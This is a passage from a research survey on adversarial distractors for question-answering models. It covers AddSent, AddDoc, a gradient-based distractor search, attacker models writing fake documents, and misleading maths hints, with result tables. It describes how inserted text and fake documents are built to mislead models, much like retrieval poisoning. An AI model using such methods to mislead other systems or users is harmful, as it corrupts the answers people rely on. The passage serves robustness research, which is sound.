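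The clean scores fit this explanation. The indicators made no difference to clean accuracy after ordinary training, but after adversarial training they raised it by one point, recovering most of the accuracy lost in training on distractors. The AddSent scores fit less well, because the indicators added about the same amount after ordinary training (2.15 points) as after adversarial training (1.96). The second gain is larger only as a share of the gap between AddSent and clean accuracy, at 30% of 6.5 points compared with 5% of 42. Both gains are also small enough that repeating the training could change them noticeably, since two models trained with the same AddSentDiverse recipe differed by 0.6 points.

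WordNet can also help considerably without any distractors in training, if the network makes more use of it. In *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wang and Jiang (2018) link two words whenever a chain of up to three WordNet relations connects them, and build these links into the network's attention so that it can connect "help" in a question with "facilitate" in the passage. The network scored 60.1 on AddSent, and replacing its attention with standard versions lowered its score by 7.8 points there and 4.2 on clean passages. That replacement changed the network's design as well as removing WordNet, so WordNet may not account for all 7.8 points. The links also serve a different purpose from the antonym indicator. Wang and Jiang's examples are synonyms and broader terms, which help a model find the right sentence when its wording differs from the question's.

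A more serious doubt is that the indicators depend on antonyms listed in WordNet, which AddSent also uses to make its antonym swaps. Unless a crowdworker edited the word, a swap in AddSent is almost certain to turn the indicator on. If someone wrote "overseas television distribution" instead, WordNet might not list "overseas" as an antonym of "domestic", and the indicator would stay off. Wang and Bansal report results for the indicators only on AddSent and clean passages, so the two-point gain may be specific to AddSent. A fairer test would use antonyms from another source. *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) describes a version of AddSentDiverse that could supply them, since it also draws on ConceptNet, another database of relations between words.

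The indicators may be unnecessary for newer networks. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, found that antonym pairs and synonym pairs have much the same cosine similarities in both older and newer embedding models. But the vectors contain the difference in a less obvious form. Given vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, a small neural network distinguished antonyms from synonyms with 84.6% accuracy on words it had not trained on, compared with 63.5% for GloVe.

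In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognize the relation between two words from a language model's internal activations. For antonyms, its accuracy at the best layer was 73% with GPT-2 and 98% with Llama 3.1 8B. Llama's activations already contain the information that the hand-made indicators supply, though the model may not use it when answering a question.

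### The errors that remained

Wang and Bansal also examined the AddSent errors of their best model, which used both the indicators and adversarial training. In 88 cases (63.7%), the model also got the question wrong on the unaltered passage. In 46 others (33.3%), it chose an answer from the distractor. These percentages imply about 138 errors in total.

So only about 50 of the errors were new, and 46 of those (92%) came from the distractor. That share is close to the 96.6% that Jia and Liang had found for models without adversarial training, though training made such errors far less common. AddSent has 1,000 questions, so the 46 errors account for up to 4.6 points of F1, most of the remaining 5.6-point gap between AddSent and clean accuracy. More training on distractors would probably do little for the other 88 errors.

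Some of the 46 failures are faults in the test, because the distractor was malformed and actually answered the question. At the rate Jia and Liang found, one in 100, a test of 1,000 questions would have about ten such distractors. That hardly matters when a model fails on hundreds of questions, but it matters a good deal when the model fails on only 46.

The rest of the 46 were mainly distractors with swapped names, which the indicators don't address. AddSent also changes names more often than anything else. In the 100 sentences that misled BiDAF, Jia and Liang counted 75 with a changed name, 33 with an antonym and 17 with a changed number or date, with some sentences counted more than once. Handling antonyms perfectly would therefore still have left most of the problem unsolved.

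The system in Chen and Durrett's *Robust Question Answering Through Sub-part Alignment* (2020) splits the question and the passage into small parts and matches each part of the question to one in the passage. To choose a distractor's answer, it has to match two different names, such as "Super Bowl 50" and "Champ Bowl", and these mismatches were the typical cause of its errors. When Chen and Durrett prohibited such matches, F1 rose by 8.6 points to 71.4, but the system could answer only 60% of the questions. Sometimes it found no path from the sentence with the right name to the one with the answer.

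*Model Agnostic Answer Reranking System for Adversarial Question Answering* (Majumder, Samant and Durrett, 2021) uses an even simpler rule, which requires no retraining. It takes a trained model's ten best answers, counts how many words from the question's names occur in each answer's sentence, and picks the answer with the highest count. On the altered AddSent questions alone, this raised BERT's F1 from 40.9 to 61.2 and BiDAF's from 21.4 to 45.4.

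Reading involves checking names, but checking names alone is not enough. The rule lowered BERT's clean score from 89.4 to 80.2. For example, on a question about how long the fighting in the Seven Years War lasted, it favored the sentence that names the war over the one that says the fighting was largely over in six years. The rule also helped much less against distractors that were not built from the question.

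Majumder and colleagues argue that because such a crude rule does this well on AddSent, a good score there can't show that a more complex defense has learned anything better. The same doubt applies to AddSentDiverse, which varies the distractor's position and fake answer but still swaps the question's names. A model trained on it could learn to look for missing names, and that check would miss a distractor that kept every name and changed only the verb.

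## Using several distractors, whole documents and mixtures

AddSentDiverse adds one sentence to each passage and always builds it from the question in the same way, so a model could learn to look for that sentence. Maharana and Bansal tried to prevent this by varying the number and kind of distractors. In *Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension*, they trained RoBERTa-base on SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD in which the model should decline to answer some questions because the passage doesn't contain the answer.

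They introduced three new types:

- AddKSentDiverse inserts several AddSentDiverse sentences, each at its own random place. For the question "Which county is developing its business center?", one sentence is "The county of Switzerland is developing its art periphery." The other is the same except that it ends in "home center".
- AddAnswerPosition repeats the correct answer in a sentence that doesn't answer the question. The passage names the Rankine cycle as the thermodynamic basis of the steam engine, and the distractor is "Rankine cycle is the air engine's thermodynamic basis."
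- InvalidateAnswer inserts a distractor and deletes the sentence that contains the correct answer, so the model should now decline. For a question about the official home of the Scottish Parliament since 2004, the new sentence is about the "unofficial abroad" of the Welsh Assembly.

Ordinary F1 can't detect when a model takes its answer from the wrong place on AddAnswerPosition, because it scores only the answer's words. Maharana and Bansal therefore marked such answers as wrong. They admit that the answer's source makes no practical difference to a user, but a model is right for the wrong reason if it takes "Rankine cycle" from a sentence about air engines.

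They also used two kinds of paraphrase, which insert nothing. One replaces words around the answer with synonyms, and the other rewords the question.

### Training on an equal mixture

Maharana and Bansal paired every training example with one altered version, of a type chosen at random, and trained RoBERTa further on the combined data. They also trained a model on AddSentDiverse distractors alone and tested it on four types it had not seen. The F1 scores on SQuAD 2.0 were:

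| Test | No adversarial training | Equal mixture | AddSentDiverse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 81.17 | 78.83 | – |
| One distractor | 65.50 | 68.00 | – |
| Two distractors | 45.31 | 79.44 | 76.52 |
| Correct answer repeated | 68.91 | 80.16 | – |
| Answer removed | 77.75 | 91.41 | 70.91 |
| Question reworded | 43.67 | 60.91 | 45.23 |
| Answer sentence reworded | 71.97 | 76.42 | 77.28 |

Training on the mixture raised the score on all six altered tests and lowered clean accuracy by 2.34 points. Without adversarial training, a second distractor lowered the score more than the first did, while a third lowered it only from 45.31 to 43.49. Some of the errors are probably due to flaws in the tests, since a human annotator who read 96 altered examples, 16 of each type, picked the right answer for 85.6% of the questions.

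### Two odd results

After training on the mixture, RoBERTa scored 11.4 points higher with two distractors than with one, although two should be harder. The model may have learned to reject sentences that closely resemble each other, but this is an inference from the scores and not a finding of the paper. Two distractors made from the same question are near-duplicates, as the two about Switzerland are, and other sentences in the passage are unlikely to be. This cue would help the model with pairs of distractors but not with single ones.

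This can't be the main reason, though. The model trained only on AddSentDiverse never saw a pair in training and still scored 76.52 on pairs, so seeing them added perhaps three points. The score of 68.00 on single distractors is stranger. It is only 2.5 points above the score without adversarial training, whereas Wang and Bansal's network gained 34.5 points on AddSent from training on AddSentDiverse. When Maharana and Bansal repeated the mixture experiment on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, the model scored 61.13 with one distractor and 62.31 with two. Something specific to SQuAD 2.0 therefore seems to hold down the single-distractor score, but it is unclear from the published results what it is.

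Both NewsQA scores are also higher than that model's clean accuracy of 58.08. A distractor should not raise the score, so the model may be using it as a hint, unless the altered passages happened to come with easier questions.

The other odd result is the score of 91.41 on passages with the answer removed, which is 12.6 points above clean accuracy. Much of the gap arises because declining is always correct when the answer is gone, so a model can score well by declining every time. On clean passages, it has to find the right words. The comparison with clean accuracy is therefore misleading, but the rise from 77.75 still needs an explanation.

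The model may have learned to decline more readily (again an inference), which would also make it miss some clean questions that have answers. Or it may have learned to notice the deletion, for instance from a pronoun that no longer refers to anything. The second explanation is less likely, because a later model in the same paper scored 90.18 on this test after training on a mixture with no answer-removed passages.

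### Types that the model had not seen

Training on AddSentDiverse alone transferred unevenly. The score with two distractors rose from 45.31 to 76.52, but the program that wrote the training distractors also wrote both of these, so this test differs little from the training data. Rewording the answer sentence became 5.3 points less harmful, but the score on reworded questions rose only from 43.67 to 45.23.

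On passages with the answer removed, the score fell from 77.75 to 70.91. Maharana and Bansal take this as a sign that distractors mislead models more easily when the answer is missing. The training data may also have contributed, because whenever an answerable question came with a distractor, the correct answer was elsewhere in the passage. A model that learned to keep looking would choose some other phrase when it should have declined to answer.

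Adding the two kinds of paraphrase to the training data didn't fix this. A model trained on equal amounts of AddSentDiverse and both paraphrases scored 71.62 with the answer removed, but 80.87, up from 68.91, when a distractor repeated the correct answer. It had trained on neither of these types of example. Learning to reject some misleading sentences thus helped the model reject others, but didn't help it recognize that a passage had no answer, because that required a different response.

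### Searching for the right proportions

An equal mixture was an arbitrary choice, and it lowered clean accuracy. Maharana and Bansal therefore had a program search for better proportions. In each round, the program picks a probability for every type of alteration, alters the training data accordingly, trains the model and measures F1 on development questions. It uses that score to choose the next probabilities.

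They compared two ways of making the choice. AutoAugment, which they adapted from image classification, uses a small neural network trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes rules that combine one of four distractor types (or none), one of two paraphrases (or none) and one of six probabilities. That gives 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 possible rules, and a policy has three of them, so there are 90³ = 729,000 policies. Their own method, BayesAugment, gives each of twelve types and combinations a probability anywhere between 0 and 1. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores so far, which yields a predicted score μ(x) for any untried set of probabilities x and an uncertainty σ(x). The next set to try is the one with the highest optimistic estimate,

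μ(x) + κσ(x),

where κ sets how strongly the search favors sets it knows little about. BayesAugment needed 100 rounds and at most two days on two graphics cards. AutoAugment took more than 1,000 rounds and up to six days.

The search could aim at accuracy on SQuAD itself or on another dataset. In the second case, the model still trained only on SQuAD, and the other dataset supplied just the development questions. These are the F1 scores on separate test questions from SQuAD 2.0, from NewsQA and from TriviaQA, whose questions come with web pages:

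| Training on SQuAD | SQuAD 2.0 | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alterations | 80.64 | 44.95 | 36.01 |
| Equal mixture | 78.42 | 46.30 | 37.83 |
| AutoAugment | 81.06 | 46.82 | 37.88 |
| BayesAugment | 80.88 | 48.95 | 40.99 |

BayesAugment raised the score by 4.0 points on NewsQA and 5.0 on TriviaQA, on test passages with nothing inserted. This is the best evidence that adversarial training of this kind can help on ordinary data. Even the equal mixture helped a little on both datasets, though it lowered the SQuAD score. BayesAugment also added 1.5 to 2.2 points on German, Russian and Turkish questions, which Maharana and Bansal translated into English for the model.

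The policies also use paraphrases, and no run used distractors alone, so it is unclear how much of this comes from distractors. The TriviaQA policy gives a probability of 0.91 to rewording the answer sentence and 0.83 to rewording the question. The size of the gains is also uncertain. On the development questions, which the search used to choose the policy, BayesAugment gained only 1.4 points on NewsQA and 2.4 on TriviaQA. The gains on the test questions were twice as large, which is surprising because a policy normally does better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

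For accuracy on SQuAD itself, BayesAugment set nine of the twelve probabilities to 0, including those for multiple distractors and repeated answers. It kept single distractors at 0.29, answer removal at 1.0 and synonyms at 0.61, and gained 0.24 points. Distractors seem to help more when the test passages differ from the training passages.

Robustness also transferred to the new domain. On NewsQA passages with an inserted distractor, the model tuned for NewsQA scored 49.54, compared with 42.39 for the model trained on unaltered SQuAD.

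### Planting whole documents

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) used whole documents as distractors instead of single sentences. They worked with HotpotQA, a set of 113,000 multi-hop questions, which are meant to require facts from two documents. Each question comes with the two supporting documents and eight others that share words with it.

One question concerns the title that Kasper Schmeichel's father won in a 1992 vote by the IFFHS, a football statistics body. A model is meant to find that his father is Peter Schmeichel and then look up what Peter won. But only one document mentions such a vote, so a model can find the answer by matching "voted", "IFFHS" and "1992", without identifying the father. Jiang and Bansal found this kind of shortcut in 26 of 50 questions they sampled.

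The AddDoc procedure inserts a document that makes the shortcut lead to two answers. One example question asks for the headquarters of the company where the singer Sachin Warrier used to work. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai.

1. AddDoc copies the supporting document that contains the answer, here the one about Tata Consultancy Services.
2. It replaces the answer with a word that has a similar GloVe vector, so "Mumbai" becomes "Delhi". In a longer answer it changes a single word, and "World's Best Goalkeeper" becomes "World's Best Defender".
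3. It replaces the document's title, wherever it occurs, with the title of a random other document. The copy now describes an Indian technology company called "Valencia Street Circuit Limited", with headquarters in Delhi. If the title of the other supporting document appears in the copy, AddDoc replaces that too.
4. It adds a real document that mentions the new title.

Step 3 keeps the original answer correct by ensuring that the company in Delhi has no connection to Warrier. Without this step, the documents would place Warrier's employer in both Mumbai and Delhi. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 examples and found none in which a planted document contradicted the answer.

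Step 4 removes a cue that step 3 creates. A random title would appear nowhere else among the documents, while the document about Warrier mentions Tata by name. A model could then reject every document whose title no other document mentions, without using the question. To test for this, Jiang and Bansal trained some models without step 4 and tested them on data with it. The models did equally well, so they had apparently not relied on the titles. Jiang and Bansal kept the step in case later models would. Their test rules out only this cue, though few studies of adversarial training test for any such cue.

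### Results on planted documents

Jiang and Bansal compared a standard one-step network with a two-step network, which first looks for the entity that links the documents (Tata) and then for the answer. They trained each network with and without HotpotQA's labels for evidence sentences. With the labels, the network also had to classify every sentence as evidence or not. The adversarial training data had four planted documents, inserted at random positions, for each supporting document that contained the answer.

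The scores measure exact match, because F1 would give partial credit to a fake answer such as "World's Best Defender", which shares words with the correct one.

| Network | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: planted | Adversarial training: clean | Adversarial training: planted | Adversarial training: twice as many planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 42.32 | 26.67 | 41.55 | 37.65 | 34.14 |
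| One-step, evidence labels | 43.12 | 34.00 | 45.12 | 44.65 | 43.42 |
| Two-step | 47.68 | 34.71 | 45.71 | 40.72 | 37.26 |
| Two-step, evidence labels | 46.41 | 32.30 | 47.08 | 46.87 | 44.28 |

Adversarial training helped all four networks, but planted documents still lowered scores by 4 to 5 points when the networks were trained without evidence labels, compared with 0.5 points or less when they were trained with them. Adversarial training also reduced clean accuracy by 0.8 and 2.0 points without the labels, but raised it by 2.0 and 0.7 points with them. This is probably because the labels allow training to penalize a network directly for treating a sentence in a planted document as evidence, whereas the final answer alone doesn't show where the network went wrong.

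Under ordinary training the labels were less dependable, adding 7.3 points on planted documents for the one-step network but subtracting 2.4 for the two-step network. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022) report in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation* that Tu and colleagues also improved results on adversarial examples by training on the chain of reasoning.

Putting the planted documents first instead of in random places changed no score by more than 0.4 points, which is what training with random placement should achieve. Doubling the number of planted documents lowered all four scores, by 1.2 points for the one-step network with evidence labels and by 2.6 to 3.5 points for the others.

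Jiang and Bansal also looked at the questions that the one-step network got right on clean data but wrong with planted documents. After ordinary training, 96.3% of the wrong answers overlapped a planted document, and after adversarial training 95.4% did. Adversarial training made the errors rarer but hardly changed their source. These percentages somewhat overstate the role of the planted documents, because planted documents make up a large part of the text. Some wrong answers also spanned several documents, so they were almost certain to overlap a planted one.

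### Recovery without multi-hop reasoning

A network can recover much of its score without learning to connect documents. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) built a version of BERT that reads each HotpotQA paragraph separately and picks the answer from the most promising one. It cannot combine paragraphs, yet it scored 67.08 F1. When they replaced the eight irrelevant paragraphs with real Wikipedia paragraphs that the model had rated likely to contain the answer, its score fell to 46.84.

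After retraining on paragraphs chosen in this way, the same model scored 60.10, regaining 66% of the loss. This is close to the 70% that Jiang and Bansal's one-step network regained without evidence labels, but Min and colleagues used different paragraphs and a different metric, so the match may be a coincidence. Their model recovered without learning multi-hop reasoning, so a similar recovery elsewhere doesn't prove that a model has learned it.

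Some later language models withstand AddDoc without any such training. Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tested two Llama 2 models and Mixtral on 2,000 AddDoc examples, and none scored lower than on the originals. They argue that a planted document fails to mislead these models because it makes no reference to the other documents. So they had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but false chain of reasoning. For a question about the 2003 remake of a 1983 driving game, one paragraph introduces a different game from 1983 and the other names the creator of its remake.

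These chains misled the models. Two false paragraphs lowered GPT-3.5's F1 by 20.6 points, and four lowered it by 35.4. With four, GPT-4's F1 fell by 14 points. The effect is smaller for newer models. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) rewrote multi-hop questions around invented facts, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and added false chains that branch off at each step. The chains lowered exact match by 3.1 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 5.5 for the small Qwen2.5-7B.

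Current training data has moved in the same direction. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) mixes random documents with passages written by a larger model. These passages follow part of the correct chain and then lead to a wrong conclusion. The paper discards any passage that contains the right answer or makes the question ambiguous.

### How much altered data to use

The main studies used very different proportions of altered data. In *A Robust Adversarial Training Approach to Machine Reading Comprehension*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained four networks on the same AddSentDiverse data, which makes their results useful for comparison. The scores below are for clean passages, in exact match for Jiang and Bansal and in F1 for the rest.

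| Study | Network | Altered share of training data | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and Liang | BiDAF | about 50% | 75.8 | 75.1 | −0.7 |
| Wang and Bansal | BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 20% | 84.65 | 83.49 | −1.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | QANet | 20% | 83.3 | 80.7 | −2.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT-base | 20% | 88.4 | 88.3 | −0.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | BERT-large | 20% | 90.6 | 90.4 | −0.2 |
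| Liu and colleagues | ERNIE 2.0 | 20% | 92.5 | 92.2 | −0.3 |
| Maharana and Bansal | RoBERTa-base | 50%, equal mixture | 81.17 | 78.83 | −2.3 |
| Jiang and Bansal | One-step | up to 29% | 42.32 | 41.55 | −0.8 |
| Jiang and Bansal | One-step, evidence labels | up to 29% | 43.12 | 45.12 | +2.0 |
| Min and colleagues | Single-paragraph BERT | 100% | 67.08 | 59.12 | −8.0 |

The share of training data that is altered doesn't reliably predict how many points a model loses. BiDAF lost less with half its data altered than QANet did with a fifth. When trained on identical data, QANet lost 2.6 points and the three pretrained networks lost 0.3 or less. But pretraining doesn't guarantee a small loss, since RoBERTa lost 2.3 points when trained on the equal mixture. That mixture differed from AddSentDiverse in its proportion of altered data, its types of alteration and its version of SQuAD, so the table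 isn't enough to determine which of these caused the larger loss.

The largest loss on original examples came when Min and colleagues replaced the irrelevant paragraphs in every training example, which left no original examples in the training data. All the other studies kept the original examples and added altered ones. *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) reports that multi-hop models retrained on several sets of adversarial examples scored about the same or slightly higher on clean data.

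Only Maharana and Bansal directly compared different numbers of altered examples. They used the policy tuned for NewsQA to add one, two or three for each original, which gave NewsQA scores of 49.73, 49.84 and 49.62. These scores differ by at most 0.22 points, less than repeated training runs can, so it is safer to conclude that adding more than one altered example per original made no difference. Maharana and Bansal instead interpret the last score as a sign that too many altered examples start to hurt performance.

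A 20% share is a sensible starting point for a pretrained network. At that share, BERT-base's score on AddSent rose from 49.9 to 80.4, while its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 points.

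## Generating distractors from the model being trained

People designed each kind of distractor described so far by guessing what might mislead a model. A model can train on all of them and still fail on a kind that nobody thought of. Liu and colleagues therefore tried to avoid handwritten rules. Their program searches for text that misleads the current model, adds it to the training passages, retrains the model, and repeats.

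AddAny also searches for misleading words, but its word-by-word search is far too slow for a whole training set. Liu and colleagues instead use gradients, which show how to change all of the inserted text at once. Gradients can't be applied to words directly, because there is nothing halfway between "book" and "movie". The search therefore adjusts vectors, as Miyato and colleagues' method does, but then turns them into real words.

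### How the search works

The process starts with a model that has already trained on SQuAD. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks 5% of the training examples at random. In each passage, it inserts a block of ten new vectors at a random place between sentences.
2. It draws up a list of at most 200 candidate words. The list includes common words, words whose vectors are close to those in the question and answer, and related words from WordNet, such as synonyms and antonyms.
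3. It makes each inserted vector a weighted average of the candidates' vectors. Then it holds the model fixed and adjusts the weights, for up to 200 steps, to push the model towards a wrong answer.
4. At each of the ten places, it keeps the word with the largest weight.
5. It puts these ten words into the passage, keeps the correct answer as the label, adds the altered passages to the training data and retrains the model.

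The main experiments run for at most five rounds. Altered passages from earlier rounds stay in the data, so by the end they make up about a fifth of it, a proportion similar to that in AddSentDiverse.

Step 4 can partly undo step 3. Suppose the best vector for one place is 40% "engine", 35% "quality" and 25% "theory". The program keeps only "engine", although it was the mixture that misled the model.

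### What the search tries to minimize

The search adjusts the weights to minimize a loss with three parts:

L = L_a + λ_c·L_c + R_s.

L_a is the answer loss. The program marks a few of the ten places, in the middle of the block, as the fake answer. If the model gives probability P(s) to an answer that starts at the first of these places and P(e) to one that ends at the last, then

L_a = −½ [log P(s) + log P(e)].

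The answer loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1 when both probabilities rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so minimizing the loss makes the model more confident in the fake answer.

L_c, the context loss, concerns the correct answer, whose start and end have probabilities P(s*) and P(e*):

L_c = ½ [log P(s*) + log P(e*)].

This loss has no minus sign, so minimizing it lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, whatever answer the model chooses instead. Liu and colleagues set the loss's weight λ_c to 0.5.

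R_s is a similarity term, added for variety:

R_s = λ_q·sim(inserted text, question) + λ_a·sim(inserted text, answer sentence).

The program computes sim by adding up the word vectors of each text and taking the cosine between the two sums. It randomly sets each weight to 10 or −10 for every batch. A weight of −10 favors text that resembles the question, as AddSent's distractors do, and a weight of 10 favors text that doesn't.

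Liu and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn and retrained BERT-base. Its average F1 on five adversarial test sets was 59.0 without any defense and 73.0 with the full method. It fell to 64.1 without the answer loss, 69.7 without the similarity term and 70.9 without the context loss. The answer loss contributes most, which fits the location of the errors. When an inserted text misled the model, more than two thirds of the wrong answers overlapped that text, and the others tended to be nearby.

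The generated distractors are gibberish. One question asks what phlogiston theory, an old account of burning, left out, and the correct answer from the passage is air. When the search targeted the pretrained model ERNIE 2.0, it produced "something on not absent theory absent nor idea lighter quality", and the model answered "lighter quality". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such strings wouldn't confuse a person, and expect more meaningful text to work better in training.

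### Five test sets

AddSent and AddAny supply two of the five test sets, with 1,000 questions each. Liu and colleagues built the other three:

- AddAnyExtend is their own version of AddAny with a larger choice of words, including words from the passage.
- AddAnsCtx repeats the sentence that contains the correct answer, but with the answer cut out. In the phlogiston passage, the added text begins "did not play a role in phlogiston theory", without the word "Air". BERT-base then answered "buoyancy", a word from elsewhere in the passage.
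- AddNegAns turns the answer sentence into one that denies a fake answer, much as "I like this book" might become "I do not like this movie".

These are BERT-base's F1 scores after four kinds of training:

| Training | Clean | AddSent | AddAny | AddAnyExtend | AddAnsCtx | AddNegAns | Average of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD alone | 88.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 | 52.8 | 74.4 | 69.9 | 59.0 |
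| With AddSentDiverse | 88.3 | 80.4 | 84.9 | 61.2 | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.4 |
| With generated distractors | 87.9 | 57.2 | 83.5 | 70.7 | 76.9 | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| With both | 87.8 | 81.7 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 79.2 | 79.1 |

The two methods have similar averages but do well on different test sets. Generated distractors recovered 88% of the F1 that BERT-base had lost on AddAny, but only 19% of what it had lost on AddSent. So a model can learn to ignore strings of gibberish and still be misled by a grammatical sentence about the wrong person. AddSentDiverse recovered 79% of the loss on AddSent, but less than a quarter of the loss on each of the three new sets.

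### How general the gains are

Liu and colleagues describe their method as the more general of the two. On the three new sets, it raised F1 by 4.7 points on average across four networks, compared with 1.7 for AddSentDiverse. Separating the test sets weakens this argument. The figures below are average gains over training on SQuAD alone, for QANet, BERT-base, BERT-large and ERNIE 2.0:

| Test set | With AddSentDiverse | With generated distractors |
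|---|---|---|
| AddSent | +26.6 | +4.4 |
| AddAny | +21.3 | +24.9 |
| AddAnyExtend | +4.6 | +11.2 |
| AddAnsCtx | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| AddNegAns | +0.2 | +2.0 |

Most of the advantage on the new sets comes from AddAnyExtend, which consists of gibberish similar to the training text. On AddAnsCtx and AddNegAns, which look like ordinary prose, training on the generated distractors gained only 1.5 points on average. Most of that gain came from BERT-base, and the other three networks gained an average of 0.4 points.

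Some networks also had little room to improve on these two sets. ERNIE 2.0 scored 89.1 on AddNegAns before any adversarial training, only 3.4 points below its clean accuracy. But BERT-base lost 14.0 points on AddAnsCtx and 18.5 on AddNegAns, and training on generated distractors recovered only 2.5 and 7.0 of those points, respectively.

Each method generally helps most against distractors like its own. The clear exception is AddSentDiverse. Its distractors are mostly grammatical sentences, but training on them raised the three pretrained networks' AddAny scores by 21.8 to 37.1 points, about as much as training on gibberish did. Liu and colleagues note that AddSentDiverse and AddAny texts resemble the question and the answer sentence to a similar degree. A model that learns not to take answers from sentences packed with the question's words would resist both.

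This can't be the whole explanation, because QANet's AddAny score fell by 0.5 points after training on the same AddSentDiverse data. It also lost 2.5, 3.6 and 4.1 points on the three new sets. Its clean accuracy fell by 2.6 points, so much of this may be a general loss of accuracy rather than a new weakness to those distractors.

Training on both AddSentDiverse and generated distractors works better than training on either alone. With both, BERT-base had its best score on four of the five sets, and its clean accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The benefit was smaller for stronger networks. Adding generated distractors to AddSentDiverse raised the five-set average by 3.7 points for BERT-base, 2.3 for BERT-large and 1.4 for ERNIE 2.0.

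All five test sets were fixed, with the distractor at the end of the passage. Using fixed sets matters most for AddAny and AddAnyExtend, because retraining may make their old strings harmless while new ones would still work. Liu and colleagues did not rerun AddAny's search on the retrained models.

The training loop attacks the retrained model in every round. The attack's loss rose as training went on, so misleading vectors became harder to find, but this only shows resistance to the search used in training. In a longer run of 14 rounds, BERT-base's scores improved little after the fourth or fifth.

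### Language models that write the distractors

Language models can write fluent distractors, which removes the problem of gibberish. In *ATM*, Zhu, Yan and colleagues (2024) trained two models against each other. The attacker, Mistral 7B, writes fake documents about a question, and Llama 2 7B answers the question from a shuffled list of real and fake documents.

The attacker's reward is the answering model's perplexity on the correct answer when it sees only the fake document. Perplexity is high when a model finds a text unlikely:

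perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(a_t)),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and P(a_t) is the probability of each token given those before it. For each question, Zhu and colleagues take the fake documents with the highest and lowest perplexity and train the attacker to prefer the first kind. Then they train the answering model on the attacker's documents, and repeat.

The answering model's loss also has two parts. One rewards answering correctly despite the fake documents. The other, with weight α, penalizes any difference between the model's predictions with and without them. This penalty mattered on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where exact match was 46.3 before the attacks began. It reached at most 48.1 with α = 0 (ordinary adversarial training) and 54.2 with α = 0.2. With α = 0.5, it fell to 41.7 after three rounds.

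For testing, Zhu and colleagues had other language models write the fake documents, a better check on transfer than reusing the attacker. They also tested on PopQA, a dataset absent from training. The table gives exact match for some of these tests:

| Questions | Writer of the fake documents | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Mixtral-8×7B | 46.3 | 49.5 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
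| Natural Questions | Mixtral-8×22B | 48.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| Natural Questions | Llama 3 70B | 41.4 | 43.7 | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| WebQuestions | Llama 3 70B | 42.7 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 43.8 |
| PopQA | Mixtral-8×7B | 34.1 | 42.1 | 37.6 | 40.2 |

The training helped against distractors from all three models that wrote them, including one from a different model family. But later rounds did not always increase the gain, and on PopQA the second round erased more than half of it. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) includes the same alternating training in its design for a search system.

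Unlike AddSent's sentences, which are about another person or event, these fake documents may state a false answer to the question itself. The answering model then has to choose between conflicting documents, and careful reading alone may not show which one is correct.

### Does the attacker need to keep learning?

Retraining the attacker takes a lot of compute, so it matters whether a fixed set of distractors would work as well. *Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems, using a single model as both attacker and solver. The model writes misleading hints for a problem and learns by reinforcement learning to solve it with and without them. Most of the hints are arguments that begin with a valid step and then introduce a false one.

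A hint's reward is the model's success rate without it minus the success rate with it. If the model solves a problem in seven of eight attempts without the hint and three of eight with it, the reward is 7/8 − 3/8 = 0.5. If the model solves the problem only once in eight attempts without a hint, the reward cannot exceed 0.125. The reward therefore favors hints for problems the model can normally solve.

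Zhang and colleagues compared these evolving hints with two fixed sets, one written in advance by the untrained model and the other by Gemini 3 Flash. They counted the training steps on which hints lowered the success rate by more than five percentage points. Between the first and second halves of training, the share of such steps fell from 8.7% to 3.9% for the model's own fixed hints and from 3.9% to 1.0% for Gemini's. For the evolving hints, it rose from 18.4% to 20.4%. Evolving hints also gave the best accuracy on ordinary problems, so letting the attacker keep learning was worthwhile in this setting.

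To see whether the robustness carried over, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write new distractors with different instructions. The table shows how many points of accuracy these cost a 4-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GSMIR (school mathematics) | 2.96 | 3.05 |
| MMLU-Perturb (academic subjects) | 9.39 | 4.91 |
| OpenBookQA-Perturb (elementary science) | 19.03 | 16.21 |

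The loss on academic questions fell by almost half, although the model had trained only on mathematics. The loss on the mathematics test did not fall, but it was small to begin with. The comparison lacks a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning without hints. Such training might have reduced the losses too, so the misleading hints may not account for all of the improvement.

### Choosing the most misleading text in advance

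It takes less compute to generate many distractors once and keep the most effective. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) scores each irrelevant passage by the probability that a model shown only that passage will answer when it should decline. Different models mostly ranked passages in the same order, so a distractor chosen for one model is likely to mislead another.

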